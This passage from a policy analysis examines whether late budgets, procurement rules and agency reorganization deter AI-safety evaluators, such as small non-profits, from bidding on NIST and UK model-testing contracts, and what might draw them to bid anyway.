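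Small non-profits are in the most awkward position. A donor may have paid for work on biological risks and forbidden its use for anything else, so a non-profit with money in the bank cannot always use it to pay an idle cyber team. A non-profit that refuses payment from AI developers to stay independent also gives up the customers who could most easily fill a gap in government funding. Yet it may want the government contract more than any other evaluator does, because it exists to improve public testing.

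The proposed rules could both help and hinder newcomers. ExecutiveGov reports that one would remove wording that favoured established suppliers in research competitions. According to Wiley, others would require agencies to use designated government-wide contracts where they exist and to consider other existing contracts before running a new competition. An evaluator without a place on those contracts would have to work as a subcontractor or wait for an exception. For small purchases, however, officials could choose a single supplier with less formal paperwork, which might help NIST approach a specialist directly.

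### How strong is the evidence for deterrence?

The claim that budget risk deters AI evaluators is an inference from these contract terms and sums, not from any evaluator's account of abandoning a bid because of a late budget or a reorganization. The inference is reasonable for a small team with no other customers, but weak for a company the size of Deloitte.

Known bids for AI testing do not show whether late budgets and reorganizations deter evaluators from bidding. NIST's cyber tests attracted two bids, but only firms on an existing contract could compete. The UK's contract for uplift studies also attracted two, despite the steadier British budget, so two bids may be normal for work this specialized.

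NIST's purchase of chemical and biological tests is evidence that uncertainty does not strongly deter bidders. Five suppliers, including the non-profit SecureBio, signed agreements that did not guarantee any orders, even though NIST had warned that it might cancel the purchase. But the agreements let suppliers prepare without keeping a full team on standby, so they are a poor guide to how many would accept a $1 million fixed-price study that might stop halfway.

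General evidence on federal suppliers also needs careful handling, because it may not show that budget risk keeps companies from bidding. Companies that complain about late budgets in a survey may still bid. Studies of firms that leave the federal market would have to separate budget risk from other causes, including agencies' push to buy through existing contracts. A fall in the number of suppliers could come entirely from agencies combining small purchases into larger ones.

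Several other obstacles could keep a capable evaluator away even if Congress always passed its budgets on time:

- Proposals, accounting rules and security requirements cost about the same whether the contract is large or small.
- An evaluator may be unable to hire specialists at a price the government will accept, because AI companies pay more.
- Some researchers are not eligible for the clearances that classified work requires.
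- Conflict-of-interest rules may exclude an evaluator that also works for the company whose model it would test. Some evaluators may also refuse terms that let the government withhold their findings.

Paperwork should discourage evaluators throughout the year in both countries, while budget risk should matter most when stopgap funding is about to expire, for contracts with only part of their money committed, and for teams with no other work to turn to. NIST could test this by asking organizations that downloaded a solicitation but did not bid why they held back, and comparing their answers for funded and conditional contracts. Reorganization should make evaluators worry less about a single payment than about whether the institute will still want the next study.

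### Why an evaluator might bid anyway

Some evaluators would accept the risk for reasons other than the fee. If a contract lets the evaluator's own staff use the institute's access to unreleased models, they may learn more in a month than in a year with public models. But an evaluator that writes questions for the institute's staff to run may never see the model.

A government contract can also help an organization win other work. Signature Science and Scale AI both publicized their work with the institute, which suggests they saw some value in the association. But both took part, and organizations that stayed away had nothing to announce.

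Influence may matter most to universities and non-profits. A group that designs an uplift study for NIST can affect for years how other laboratories measure the same risk. OpenMined's research agreement suggests that some organizations value working with the institute even without payment.

In the earlier example, if the evaluator thinks that access, reputation and influence are together worth roughly $112,000, a contract it has already won is worth doing even if a 43-day shutdown is certain and the whole team sits idle. If it values them at $50,000, the break-even chance of a stoppage is 71%, compared with 47% if it gives them no value. These benefits don't cover payroll during the shutdown, so an evaluator without reserves might still have to decline work that it believed was worth more than it cost.
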